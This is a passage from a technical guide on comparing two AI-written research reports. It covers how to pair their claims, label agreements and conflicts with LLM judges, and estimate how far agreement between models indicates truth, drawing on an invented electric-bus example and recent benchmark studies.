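A single missed pair creates two false unique claims. If the judge doesn't pair the two claims about the depot's grid connection, the map lists "the present connection can charge the whole fleet" as unique to A and "the depot needs a larger connection" as unique to B. It then has 66 rows instead of 65 and three conflicts instead of four. A reader may accept both claims as extra findings without noticing that they contradict each other. A second pass can catch some missed pairs. For each of the 45 unique claims, the judge searches the other report again for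 anything on the same matter, whether it agrees or not.

### Narrowing down 1,800 pairs

With 40 claims in report A and 45 in report B, there are 1,800 possible pairs, of which only 20 are true matches. The usual way to narrow them down is with an embedding model, which turns each claim into a list of numbers so that claims with similar meanings get similar numbers. Keeping the five closest claims in B for each claim in A leaves 200 pairs for the judge to check.

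Hossain and Karmaker measured how often this shortlist contains the true counterpart, using a small embedding model. Applied to the 14 agreements and 4 conflicts in the bus example, their rates give:

| Candidates kept per claim | Pairs to check | Agreements still findable | Conflicts still findable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 63%, or about 9 of 14 | 37%, or 1 to 2 of 4 |
| 5 | 200 | 92%, or about 13 of 14 | 80%, or about 3 of 4 |
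| All 45 | 1,800 | 14 of 14 | 4 of 4 |

So even with five candidates, the office should expect to lose about one conflict before the judge compares any pairs. The rates may be lower for longer reports. Five sentences were about 15% of a typical text in the study but are only 11% of B's 45 claims, and a report with 300 claims would need many more than five candidates.

Conflicts are harder to retrieve partly because two contradictory sentences can share a topic but have opposite meanings. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that looks for contradictions in collections of workplace policies. For each clause, a model writes a new clause that would contradict it, and the system ranks the candidates partly by their similarity to this new clause. In the bus example, the model would turn "the present connection can charge the whole fleet" into "the present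 connection cannot charge the whole fleet", which is closer to what B claims. In one of the two policy collections, this raised the share of contradictions for which a correct clause appeared among the top 20 candidates from 81% to 88%. In the other, retrieval was already close to perfect.

The system also adds a sentence of context to each clause before the search. This raised the share found in the top 20 from 74% to 98% in one collection but only from 80% to 81% in the other. Searching in both directions also takes little compute, since adding the five nearest claims in A for each of B's 45 claims would leave at most 425 pairs.

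Shared citations are a poor basis for pairing claims, because citations overlapped little even between the repeated runs that Pykälä and Kaski compared. Shared names of organisations or products are a better clue.

Two short reports may not need a shortlist. In the CLASH tests, GPT-5.1 checked 490 pairs in 73 seconds with ten requests running at once. At that speed, all 1,800 pairs would take about four and a half minutes, but two reports with 300 claims each would have 90,000 pairs and take nearly four hours. Checking every pair also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly accepted 1% of the 1,780 false pairs, the map would have about 18 false matches alongside the 20 real ones.

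### One prompt or several stages

In the simplest design, the judge receives both reports and produces the whole map at once. A staged system such as CLASH first retrieves candidate pairs of clauses, then uses a small model (GPT-5 mini) to discard the clearly harmless ones and a stronger model to check each remaining pair. The stronger model also receives the five clauses before and after each clause in the pair.

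To test the system, As Sami and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in a local government's real policies and 50 in a university's. With GPT-5.1 as the final checker, the system found 76 of the 100 with 5 false alarms, and 43 of the 50 with 6. Without the surrounding clauses, GPT-5.1 found 81 and 43 but raised 29 false alarms in each collection. The context helps most where a policy states a general rule and gives the exception in the next sentence. Research reports do this too. For example, the sentence after A's claim about the grid connection might add that the claim holds only if the buses charge overnight.

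These results look much better than the 49% on conflicts in Hossain and Karmaker's benchmark, but they probably overstate how well the system works. The contradictions were planted, and about half were obvious. The count of false alarms also leaves out many wrong pairs that involved a planted clause. Most importantly for comparing two reports, the final checkers did worse on contradictions between documents. For the local government, they found 55% to 59% of these, compared with 82% to 94% of those within a single document. For the university, they found 74% to 83% between documents and 85% to 89% within one.

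For comparison, As Sami and colleagues gave Mistral-Large and Llama-4-Maverick one whole policy document at a time and asked for all the contradictions in it. Recall was above 90%, but precision was below 14%. F1 was 20% to 23%, while the staged system scored 64% to 81% on the same contradictions.

Despite its low F1, the single prompt could still be useful to someone comparing just two reports. Most policy documents contained at most one planted contradiction, and the reported rates work out to roughly three to five false alarms per document, which a person can dismiss in a few minutes. But the local-government documents averaged only about 18 clauses, so two long reports would probably produce more false alarms. The test also did not cover contradictions between documents or use GPT-5.1 for whole-document prompts.

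Other evidence suggests that stronger models handle a single prompt better. When Hossain and Karmaker asked for overlaps, conflicts and unique sentences in one prompt instead of four, Gemma-4-31B's scores changed by less than two points, while Qwen-3-8B's fell by between 7 and 22. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro found planted contradictions equally well regardless of the story's length or the distance between the two statements. But those contradictions were explicit and conspicuous, so the test does not show how well the model would find subtle ones.

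Staged systems have also found contradictions that nobody planted. CLASH found three in the university's regulations and two in US federal personnel policies, and people confirmed them against the documents. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent based on GPT-4o that searches Wikipedia for passages that may contradict a given fact and passes them to human reviewers. The paper estimates that about 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with something else in the encyclopedia.

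Hossain and Karmaker did not test the strongest closed models, so their 61% and 49% are not forecasts for a current commercial judge. The nearest results for closed models are GPT-5.2's in splitting reports and GPT-5.1's in confirming contradictions, but neither test measured how well a model finds all the agreements, conflicts and unique claims in two long reports. Newer models may do better, because training improves this skill. Training Qwen-3-8B on the benchmark's examples raised its score on conflicts from 23% with its best prompt to 51%, slightly above Gemma-4-31B's, and a quarter of the examples was enough to reach 48%.

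For two reports of ordinary length, it makes sense to use both designs. A single prompt over the full texts can catch conflicts that the embedding search misses, and the pair-by-pair check, with the surrounding sentences included, can remove many of the single prompt's false alarms. If the budget allows only one extra step, the second search for counterparts to the unique claims is probably the best choice, because missed conflicts are most likely to be among those claims.

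## Labelling each pair as agreement, conflict or difference of degree

After pairing a claim from report A with a possible counterpart in report B, the judge labels the pair. The hardest decision is whether two claims that differ can both be true. A judge that marks conflicts too readily will add many false ones to the map, while one that is too reluctant will label real contradictions as agreement.

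### A test for each label

If the judge gets only the names of the labels, it has to guess where one ends and the next begins, so its instructions should include a test for each. With the invented bus reports as examples:

| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | If either claim is true, so is the other, apart from wording and rounding. | An electric bus costs "about twice as much" or "roughly double". |
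| Conflict | Both claims concern the same fact in the same circumstances and cannot both be true. | The present grid connection can or cannot charge the whole fleet. |
| Difference of degree | Both claims give the same answer to the reader's question, but with a different size, certainty or scope. | Maintenance costs fall by 20% or by 35%. |
| Undecided | The right label depends on a date, definition, population or unit that is missing. | The range is 160 km or 240 km, and neither report gives the season. |
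| No match | The claims concern different matters, so neither is the other's counterpart. | One claim is about the battery's warranty and the other about its range. |

Hossain and Karmaker instructed their models to mark a conflict only when two sentences concern the same specific fact and cannot both be true. In addition, As Sami and colleagues require that there be some situation to which both statements apply. For example, a leave policy for faculty doesn't conflict with a stricter one for temporary staff, because no employee is subject to both.

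A pair can meet the tests for both a conflict and a difference of degree. Savings of 20% and 35% cannot both be right for the same buses over the same period, but the pair counts as a difference of degree because both figures mean that electric buses are cheaper to maintain. It becomes a conflict if the gap changes the decision. For example, if the switch pays for itself only when maintenance costs fall by at least 30%, just the higher figure supports the purchase. The judge can apply that threshold only if the transport office puts it in the instructions.

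### Differences that look like conflicts

Many apparent conflicts disappear once the reader knows what each claim refers to. Four more invented pairs show the usual causes:

| What differs | Report A | Report B | Why both can be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Diesel costs the office $4 million a year. | Diesel costs the office $5 million a year. | A's figure is for 2024 and B's is for 2026. |
| Definition | Replacing the fleet costs $96 million. | Replacing the fleet costs $110 million. | A counts only the buses, and B adds the chargers. |
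| Population | One battery in fifty needs a repair each year. | One battery in eight needs a repair each year. | A looked at buses under three years old, and B at buses over eight. |
| Unit | A bus uses 1.2 kWh per kilometre. | A bus uses 1.9 kWh per mile. | A mile is 1.6 km, so the figures agree. |

The same thing happens with real sources. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of web pages that disagree about the biggest university in the United States. The University of Phoenix comes first if online students count, while other universities have more students on campus. *Food Properties, Bioactive Components, and Human Factors*, a review of nutrition research, warns that a treatment may improve absorption in people who lack a nutrient but not in those who have enough of it. Two reports could therefore each cite a sound study and still seem to contradict each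 other.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) attributes a disagreement to change over time, rather than error, if each statement was true at its own time. It also separates answers that differ only in level of detail, such as a city and the country it is in.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts differences between search results by cause, and *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives the counts for 458 questions that experts labelled this way. The search results differed on 297 of them. In 115 cases the answers could all be correct, in 62 some were out of date, and in another 115 the sources gave different opinions or reported different research results. Only 5 differed because a source was wrong. The questions came from collections that favour disputed or changeable topics, so the shares don't describe the web as a whole.

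Models tend to find false conflicts between statements about different populations. In the university policies that As Sami and colleagues studied, a rule for faculty cannot contradict a rule for staff. Pairs of rules for different groups made up 15% of the candidates before a small model screened them and 20% afterwards. A stronger model that read each clause in context removed nearly all of them.

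### What natural language inference leaves out

Researchers have traditionally treated finding contradictions as a natural language inference (NLI) task, in which a model labels a pair of sentences. Given that the first sentence is true, the label is entailment if the second must also be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either.

Entailment can hold in one direction only. "The battery has an eight-year warranty" entails "the battery has a warranty", but the reverse is not true. A judge that uses NLI therefore has to test each pair in both directions, and only entailment both ways amounts to full agreement. Even then, the three labels don't capture differences of size, certainty or framing:

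| Pair | NLI result | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall by 20%. / Costs fall by 35%. | Contradiction | Both reports expect a saving. |
| Costs will fall. / Costs may fall. | Entailment one way, neutral the other | The reports differ in certainty. |
| Exactly half the fleet can switch by 2030. / Exactly half the fleet cannot switch by 2030. | Entailment both ways | The emphasis is opposite. |

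The second result is the same as for the two warranty claims, although those differ in detail rather than certainty. The facts in the third pair agree, so "agreement" is the right label, but the judge should add a note about the emphasis.

Specialised NLI models also do worse than general language models at finding contradictions in long documents. Sami and colleagues used one, DeBERTa-v3-base, as the final checker in their system. Its F1 was 61% on the local government's policies and 47% on the university's, compared with 84% and 87% for GPT-5.1. It missed almost all contradictions about deadlines or about who has the final say. DeBERTa is a much smaller and older model and read each pair without the surrounding text, so its three labels only partly explain its lower scores.

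### How accurately models detect conflicts

The best recent figures come from ConflictBench, a test that Liu, Halfaker and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Each of its 2,293 items is a claim with several documents. A model reads one document at a time and decides whether that document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. An item counts as a conflict if at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it.

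| Model | Precision | Recall | False alarms, whole test | False alarms, contentious questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 90% | 2% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97% | 90% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 92% | 5% | 29% |

All three are small, cheap models, so a stronger judge may do better. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues also inspected 50 of Gemini's apparent mistakes and traced 28 to faulty reference labels, some of them out of date. In another 11, a single document contained statements on both sides. Six were errors of inference, and the other five came from confusing people or things with similar names.

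ConflictBench counts a document as supporting a claim even if it backs only part of it, so the benchmark cannot measure how well a model recognises a difference of degree. An agreement map that used this rule would label many partial agreements as full ones.

Results are weaker for naturally occurring contradictions than for planted ones. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 190 pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages. The model caught 75% of the explicit contradictions but only 54% of those that required reasoning, or 67% overall. In a separate test on claims and evidence, it wrongly flagged as contradictory 31% of the pairs with too little evidence to decide, compared with 11% of the pairs in which the evidence supported the claim. Two research reports produce many pairs with too little information, because they often discuss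 the same subject without addressing the same point.

GPT-4o-mini was released in July 2024, so current judges should do better. But its age doesn't explain the whole gap, since the same model found 94% of the contradictions in a set of short sentence pairs.

The instructions matter too. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) used the same version of GPT-4o-mini with a prompt that worked through the comparison in steps, and the model detected 83% of the contradictions in a smaller selection from the same Wikipedia collection. However, that selection contained no compatible pairs, so the figure could be higher partly because the model was more likely to label any pair a conflict.

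### Why built test sets look easier

Researchers usually create a conflict by changing a detail in a true passage. One dataset in ConflictBench changes the year in which the University of Warsaw was founded, and another credits Barack Obama's memoir to Joe Biden. The two versions share most of their wording, so the changed detail is easy to spot. A contradiction between two research reports may be harder to spot, because the reports may word it entirely differently or a reader may have to combine several sentences to see it.

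Constructed test sets also tend to include non-conflicts that are easy to recognise. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues built most of ConflictBench by pairing a claim with one document that supported it and two random documents about other questions, which a model can easily dismiss. The contentious questions in the table above come with real web pages on the same topic, and their false-alarm rates were about four to seven times as high as those for the whole test. The exact rates are uncertain because this group has only 79 claims without a conflict and two older models supplied its labels, but it resembles a pair of research reports more closely than the rest of the test does.

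Most of the evidence in this field is limited by its reliance on synthetic conflicts. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. In their own test on a local government's policies, recall was 12 to 22 points lower for subtle planted contradictions than for obvious ones.

### Locating the conflict and agreeing on the label

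A judge can detect that two texts conflict without finding the sentences that conflict. MAGIC contains 1,080 pairs of short texts, each with one to four planted contradictions. Lee and colleagues ran five models three times on every pair. On average, the models detected a conflict in all three runs for 65% of the pairs, but correctly located every contradiction for 41%. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 84% and 55%.

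Contradictions that required several steps of reasoning were harder for the models. For example, one text places the town of Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins, while the other says that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Novo Jardim is in Mato Grosso. When a pair had more contradictions, the models were more likely to detect that there was one but less likely to locate all of them. Both scores were lower for longer texts, especially the location score. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so a current judge would probably score higher, but it may still base a correct verdict on the wrong sentences.

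Models also disagree about what counts as a conflict. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared claims that people and language models made about proposed US regulations. GPT-4o-mini labelled each pair of claims as "same", "related", "different" or "opposing", and four other judge models then relabelled a sample of 1,987 pairs. They confirmed only 18% to 33% of the "opposing" labels and changed most of the rest to "related", meaning that the claims make different but compatible points. When two judges both labelled a pair as either "same" or "opposing", their labels matched 71% to 84% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the claims oppose each other at all.

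In a blind check of 52 pairs, a person agreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels on 86.5%, a kappa of 0.80 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But only about a quarter of those pairs had the "opposing" label, too few to show that the label is reliable. In Hossain and Karmaker's benchmark, people agreed less often with the conflict labels than with the others. The claims in DOCKET are mostly policy opinions, so the blind check applies better to a research report's recommendations than to its figures.

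### A few conflicts among many pairs

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when real conflicts are rare. In the bus example, keeping the five closest candidates for each of A's 40 claims gives 200 pairs. Suppose all 4 real conflicts are among them, and the judge finds 3 of the 4 but wrongly flags 3% of the other 196 pairs. Then

false conflicts = 0.03 × 196 ≈ 6

precision = 3 / (3 + 6) = 1/3

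Two of every three conflicts on the judge's list would be false. On a test set with 100 conflicts and 100 other pairs, the same judge would find 75 of the conflicts and wrongly flag 3 of the other pairs, for a precision of 96%. Precision differs only because real conflicts make up 2% of the pairs in the bus example and 50% in the test set. In ConflictBench, they make up 56%.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

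| Other pairs wrongly flagged | False conflicts | Precision, with 3 real conflicts found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 75% |
| 3% | 6 | 33% |
| 16% | 31 | 9% |
| 31% | 61 | 5% |

The two highest rates come from difficult pairs, so they exaggerate the problem for a shortlist that also contains many obvious mismatches. However, a study by As Sami and colleagues found a similar pattern in real documents. In a set of US federal personnel policies, two of 30 candidate conflicts were confirmed after four models voted and people checked the sources.

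One remedy is to confirm that two claims concern the same matter before checking for conflict. If that step works perfectly, only the 20 pairs that do concern the same matter remain, and 16 of them don't conflict. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of non-conflicting pairs would then raise at least one false alarm in only about 39% of such comparisons.

### Reducing false conflicts without losing real ones

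For each pair, the judge should quote the relevant sentence from each report and state which claims cannot both be true. A simple program can check that the quotations are exact, and a reader can see within seconds whether the sentences conflict.

Quotations can also help catch missed conflicts. When Zahweh and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on documents with planted changes, it typically missed conflicts in pairs that were identical except for one name or number. Its output mentioned the difference but labelled it immaterial. A program can list every "agreement" whose quotations contain different numbers or names for a person to recheck.

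The judge should label one pair of claims at a time. Zahweh and colleagues wrote a second prompt that set four conditions for a conflict: the same subject, period and attribute, and values that exclude each other. Its recall fell from 86% to 52% when one of the two passages contained six claims instead of one, apparently because the model compared only one of the six. The prompt was meant to be stricter than the first but was not in practice, and in one test it wrongly flagged 49% of the neutral pairs as conflicts.

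With an "undecided" label, the judge doesn't have to guess when information is missing. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about complex documents, applies a similar rule to dates. If two statements give different values, the model marks a conflict when their periods overlap and no conflict when they don't. If the dates are missing and the value can change over time, it marks only a "suspected" conflict and requests the dates. The same rule could cover definitions, populations and units. The judge should also name the missing detail so that someone can look it up.

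A confidence score is a poor substitute for this label. When Zahweh and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on sentence pairs, it gave every conflict it reported a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, whether or not the model was right, so their cut-off of 0.40 never changed a verdict.

The best-supported fix is a second pass over the flagged pairs only, with the surrounding text included. The staged system that As Sami and colleagues built works this way, and the counts from before and after GPT-5.1 reread the flagged pairs show the effect:

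| Policies | Real conflicts, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Local government | 92 → 76 | 214 → 5 |
| University | 50 → 43 | 506 → 6 |

The second pass removed about 98% of the false alarms, but also about one in six of the real conflicts. At those rates, it would probably remove all 6 false conflicts in the bus example, with roughly an even chance of also removing one of the 3 real ones. Both figures are uncertain for real reports because they were measured on planted contradictions, but the benefit is large enough that a much less effective second pass would still be worthwhile.

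More elaborate second passes did not help. In tests by As Sami and colleagues, the checker's best F1 with search tools was 69% for the local government and 73% for the university, compared with 84% and 87% for a single reading in context. They suggest that the extra material gave the model unrelated reasons to explain a conflict away. Debates between several models did no better.

When GPT-5.1 rejected a real conflict, it had usually treated the two clauses as covering different situations. The judge should therefore label a rejected pair "undecided" unless it can quote the words that show the difference in date, definition, population or unit.

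## Working out how much an agreement is worth

In the invented bus example, the judge model labels 14 pairs as agreements. Some of these may be mistakes that both writers made, and a short formula estimates how many.

### A formula for two writers

Suppose both reports answer the same question, such as what an electric bus costs. Each writer is right with probability a, and their errors have correlation r. If the errors were independent, both writers would be right with probability a² and both wrong with probability (1 − a)². Correlation adds ra(1 − a) to each of these probabilities and lowers the probability that only one writer is right by twice that amount. The resulting probability that both are wrong matches the shared-error formula from Gorbett and colleagues for two equally accurate writers.

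Two right answers agree with each other. Two wrong answers agree only if they are the same, which happens with probability m. Therefore

probability that an agreed claim is true = [a² + ra(1 − a)] / {[a² + ra(1 − a)] + m[(1 − a)² + ra(1 − a)]}

With a = 0.8, r = 0.4 and m = 1, both writers are right 0.64 + 0.064 = 70.4% of the time and both wrong 0.04 + 0.064 = 10.4% of the time. An agreed claim is then true with probability 0.704 / 0.808, or 87%. The table gives the results for other values, with the expected number of false claims among the 14 agreements in brackets:

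| a = 0.8 | m = 1 | m = 0.6 | m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 94% (0.8) | 96% (0.5) | 99% (0.2) |
| r = 0.4 | 87% (1.8) | 92% (1.1) | 97% (0.4) |
| r = 1 | 80% (2.8) | 87% (1.8) | 95% (0.7) |

When r and m are both 1, the second report adds nothing, because a claim in report A alone also has an 80% chance of being true.

A correlation of 0.4 is typical of the models from different developers in the tests described earlier. An accuracy of 80% is probably a little low. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports that 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written financial research could not be verified from their citations. Some, but not all, of those claims were false. One report gave February 2024 as the closing date of a British competition investigation, while the page it cited gave 3 November. Another gave the correct price of a company takeover but cited a page that had never existed.

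The formula requires the accuracy of the claims that the two reports share, which may differ from the reports' overall accuracy. Both writers are likely to include the best-documented facts, so shared claims may be more accurate than the rest. But both writers may also repeat the same popular misconceptions, which would make shared claims less accurate.

### When two wrong answers differ

A yes-or-no claim can be wrong in only one way, so m is 1. Two writers who both get a price or a closing date wrong will often give different answers, because there are many possible wrong values, and the map shows this as a conflict. If half of all mistakes repeat the same wrong figure and the rest are scattered, m is about 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

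With a = 0.8 and r = 0.4, the odds that an agreed claim is true rise from about 7 to 1 when m is 1 to about 34 to 1 when m is 0.2.

In the multiple-choice tests that Kim and colleagues studied, m was 0.42 and 0.60. It is probably lower for open-ended facts, but not zero. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares the non-existent software packages that recent models named when writing code. On average, 22% of the names invented by a pair of models appeared in both models' lists. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, sharing 344 of their 1,005 names. These figures compare whole lists, so they don't show how often two models invent the same name in answer to the same question. The higher overlap for invented module names in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* suggests that m also varies with the kind of fact.

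Open-ended questions are also harder, which can cancel the benefit. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of science questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Suppose r is 0.4 in both formats and removing the options reduces m from 0.5 to 0.2. An agreed answer would then be right 84% of the time in either format. Two matching figures are therefore strong evidence only if the writers are reasonably good at finding them.

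### What the number of agreements does not show

A high rate of agreement doesn't mean that the agreed claims are true. In the bus example, 14 of the 20 pairs agree. Two writers with a = 0.8, r = 0.4 and m = 0.2 would produce about 14 agreements in 20 pairs, and 97% of them would be true. Two writers with a = 0.6, r = 0.4 and m = 1 would also produce about 14, but only 64% would be true. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check some of the claims.

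Gorbett and colleagues tested a partial solution to this problem. They showed each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they share a mistake, and this is clear even without knowing which statement is true. The check misses the more dangerous case, in which both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

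On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. On a fourth dataset, which covered simple facts, fewer than 3% were false. The models were open-weight and gave yes-or-no verdicts with reasoning switched off, so a research agent that looks up its answers should do better.

### One model agreeing with itself

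The largest test of whether agreement indicates correctness looked at a single model's repeated answers to the same question. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course had collected the answers by putting each question to a model 50 times. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a school mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

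In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, the model was more likely to be right when its answers agreed more, but the link was weak. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers matched, but its majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so that answer was only slightly more likely to be right when agreement was high. This is close to the formula's result for r = 1, where a second answer adds no information. Step-by-step prompting helped the mini version, whose high-agreement answers were then wrong 28% of the time.

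Some of this false agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 questions, the mini version kept the same majority answer for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 did so for 56%. Research reports have no answer options, so they don't have this problem. The answer key may also have been wrong for a few questions. Ding's results are still another reason not to rely on two runs of the same agent.

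### Agreement between different models

Ding also made a small exploratory comparison across developers, which is closer to the case of two report writers. It covered 46 GPQA questions and compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
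| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The result for Opus was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 and a Claude model agreed on 48% to 63% of the questions (22 to 29 of them), and between a fifth and just under half of the agreed answers were wrong. The sample is small and the questions are unusually hard, so these shares don't estimate the error rate for ordinary research claims. But they show that models from two developers can quite often agree on a wrong answer.

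*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) has the best evidence that agreement is a sign of correctness. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solved the same problems separately. On a set of 500 maths problems, they were unanimous on 85% and right on 99.5% of those. All their unanimous answers to AIME questions were right. In a coding test, Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs. When all four models agreed, their programs passed further tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they were split. Maths answers and program outputs can be wrong in many ways, so wrong ones are less likely to match, and agreement should be most reliable on tasks like these.

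Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with up to ten options per question. These figures probably understate the value of agreement. Liu's panel scored 46% on MMLU-Pro overall, while Chen measured 85% on a sample from the same test for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of Liu's panel. Such a large gap suggests a problem with how Liu asked or graded the questions. The GPQA figure also rests on only about 26 unanimous answers, of which 6 counted as wrong. Liu found that the grader had wrongly rejected two of these 6, and in another the models gave the right quantity per mole instead of per gram.

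The remaining errors show how separately trained models can reach the same wrong answer by reasoning. In a question about a particle accelerator, all four models made the same modelling assumption and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Two bus reports could make the same kind of error if both assumed that a battery lasts as long as the bus.

None of these studies checked claims that two long research reports agreed on. The formula still applies to such claims, but its inputs have to come from reports on the user's own kind of question.

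### Nine judges, about two votes

If two models agree but doubt remains, one could ask more models. The classic argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than wrong on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty. Three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority 90% of the time, and nine such voters do so 98% of the time.

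Language models don't meet the condition of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judge models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. To express the overlap in the judges' mistakes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

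effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2, so the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Similar tests on two other sets of sentences gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a test in which the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers gave 1.99. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94.

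Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimity was still useful, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

In Kohli's counts, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they all chose the same wrong label on only 29 of them. Each judge had only two wrong labels to choose from, yet the errors on the other 22 items still showed up as disagreements.

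Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a label that differs from the human majority may be defensible. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test did not involve research, so the figure of 2.2 may not apply to current report writers.

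### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), an influential earlier paper, seems to suggest the opposite. It found that a panel of several smaller models judged answers better than one large model did across six datasets. The panel also favoured its own members' answers less and cost less than a seventh as much.

Both results can be true because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with one large judge, while Kohli compared a panel of nine judges with its most accurate member. In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On the other two sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli needed the right answers to identify the best member. Someone without those answers may still do better with a panel than with a judge picked by reputation.

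A panel can also outperform every one of its members despite having few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt that labelled products for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. The effective number of votes measures how much the mistakes overlap and doesn't by itself predict accuracy.

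### Adding a third writer or more judges

The formula limits the number of effective votes to 1/r, however many models vote. At r = 0.4 the limit is 2.5, and two writers are worth 1.43 votes, three 1.67 and five 1.92. Large panels also added little in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), where 32 judges had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on three sets of language questions. Two other measures, which take account of how people's answers were divided, gave between 2.3 and 6.5, so the number depends on the definition.

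In a product such as Perplexity's Model Council, a third writer may make the same claim as the first two. Liu's statistical model of shared difficulty gives an estimate of how much more a reader can then trust the claim. With a = 0.8, r = 0.4 and identical wrong answers, a claim is 87% likely to be true if two writers agree, 90% if three do and 92% if four do. With independent errors, a third writer would raise the probability from 94% to 98%. The estimates for three and four writers are probably slightly too high, since Chen found that large groups fail together more often than pairwise correlations predict.

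Choosing models that make different mistakes works better than adding more models. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, but made much the same mistakes as the rest of the panel. Some of the gain in accuracy may be luck, because they chose the replacements using the answers to the same questions they used to measure accuracy.

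Extra judges serve a different purpose from extra writers. If three judges confirm that both bus reports give the same price, the reader can be surer that the reports agree, but has no new evidence that the price is correct. Extra judges help establish whether a claim is true only if they check it against evidence of their own.

### When an agreement is good evidence

The accuracy of the writers matters most. With r = 0.4 and m = 1, the formula gives:

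| Accuracy of each writer | Chance that an agreed claim is true |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% |

Agreement between the writers is worthless on yes-or-no questions that they get right only half the time. A weak second writer adds little even if the first is strong. If one writer is right 95% of the time and the other 80%, a claim on which they agree is true with probability 94.7%, which is no better than relying on the stronger writer alone. With m = 0.2, the probability rises to 98.9%.

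Agreement on a specific claim is better evidence than agreement on a vague one, because the reports could have differed in more ways. Two reports that both give June 2027 as the closing date of the national grant could have given many other dates, while two that only predict a fall in maintenance costs could otherwise have predicted only a rise or no change.

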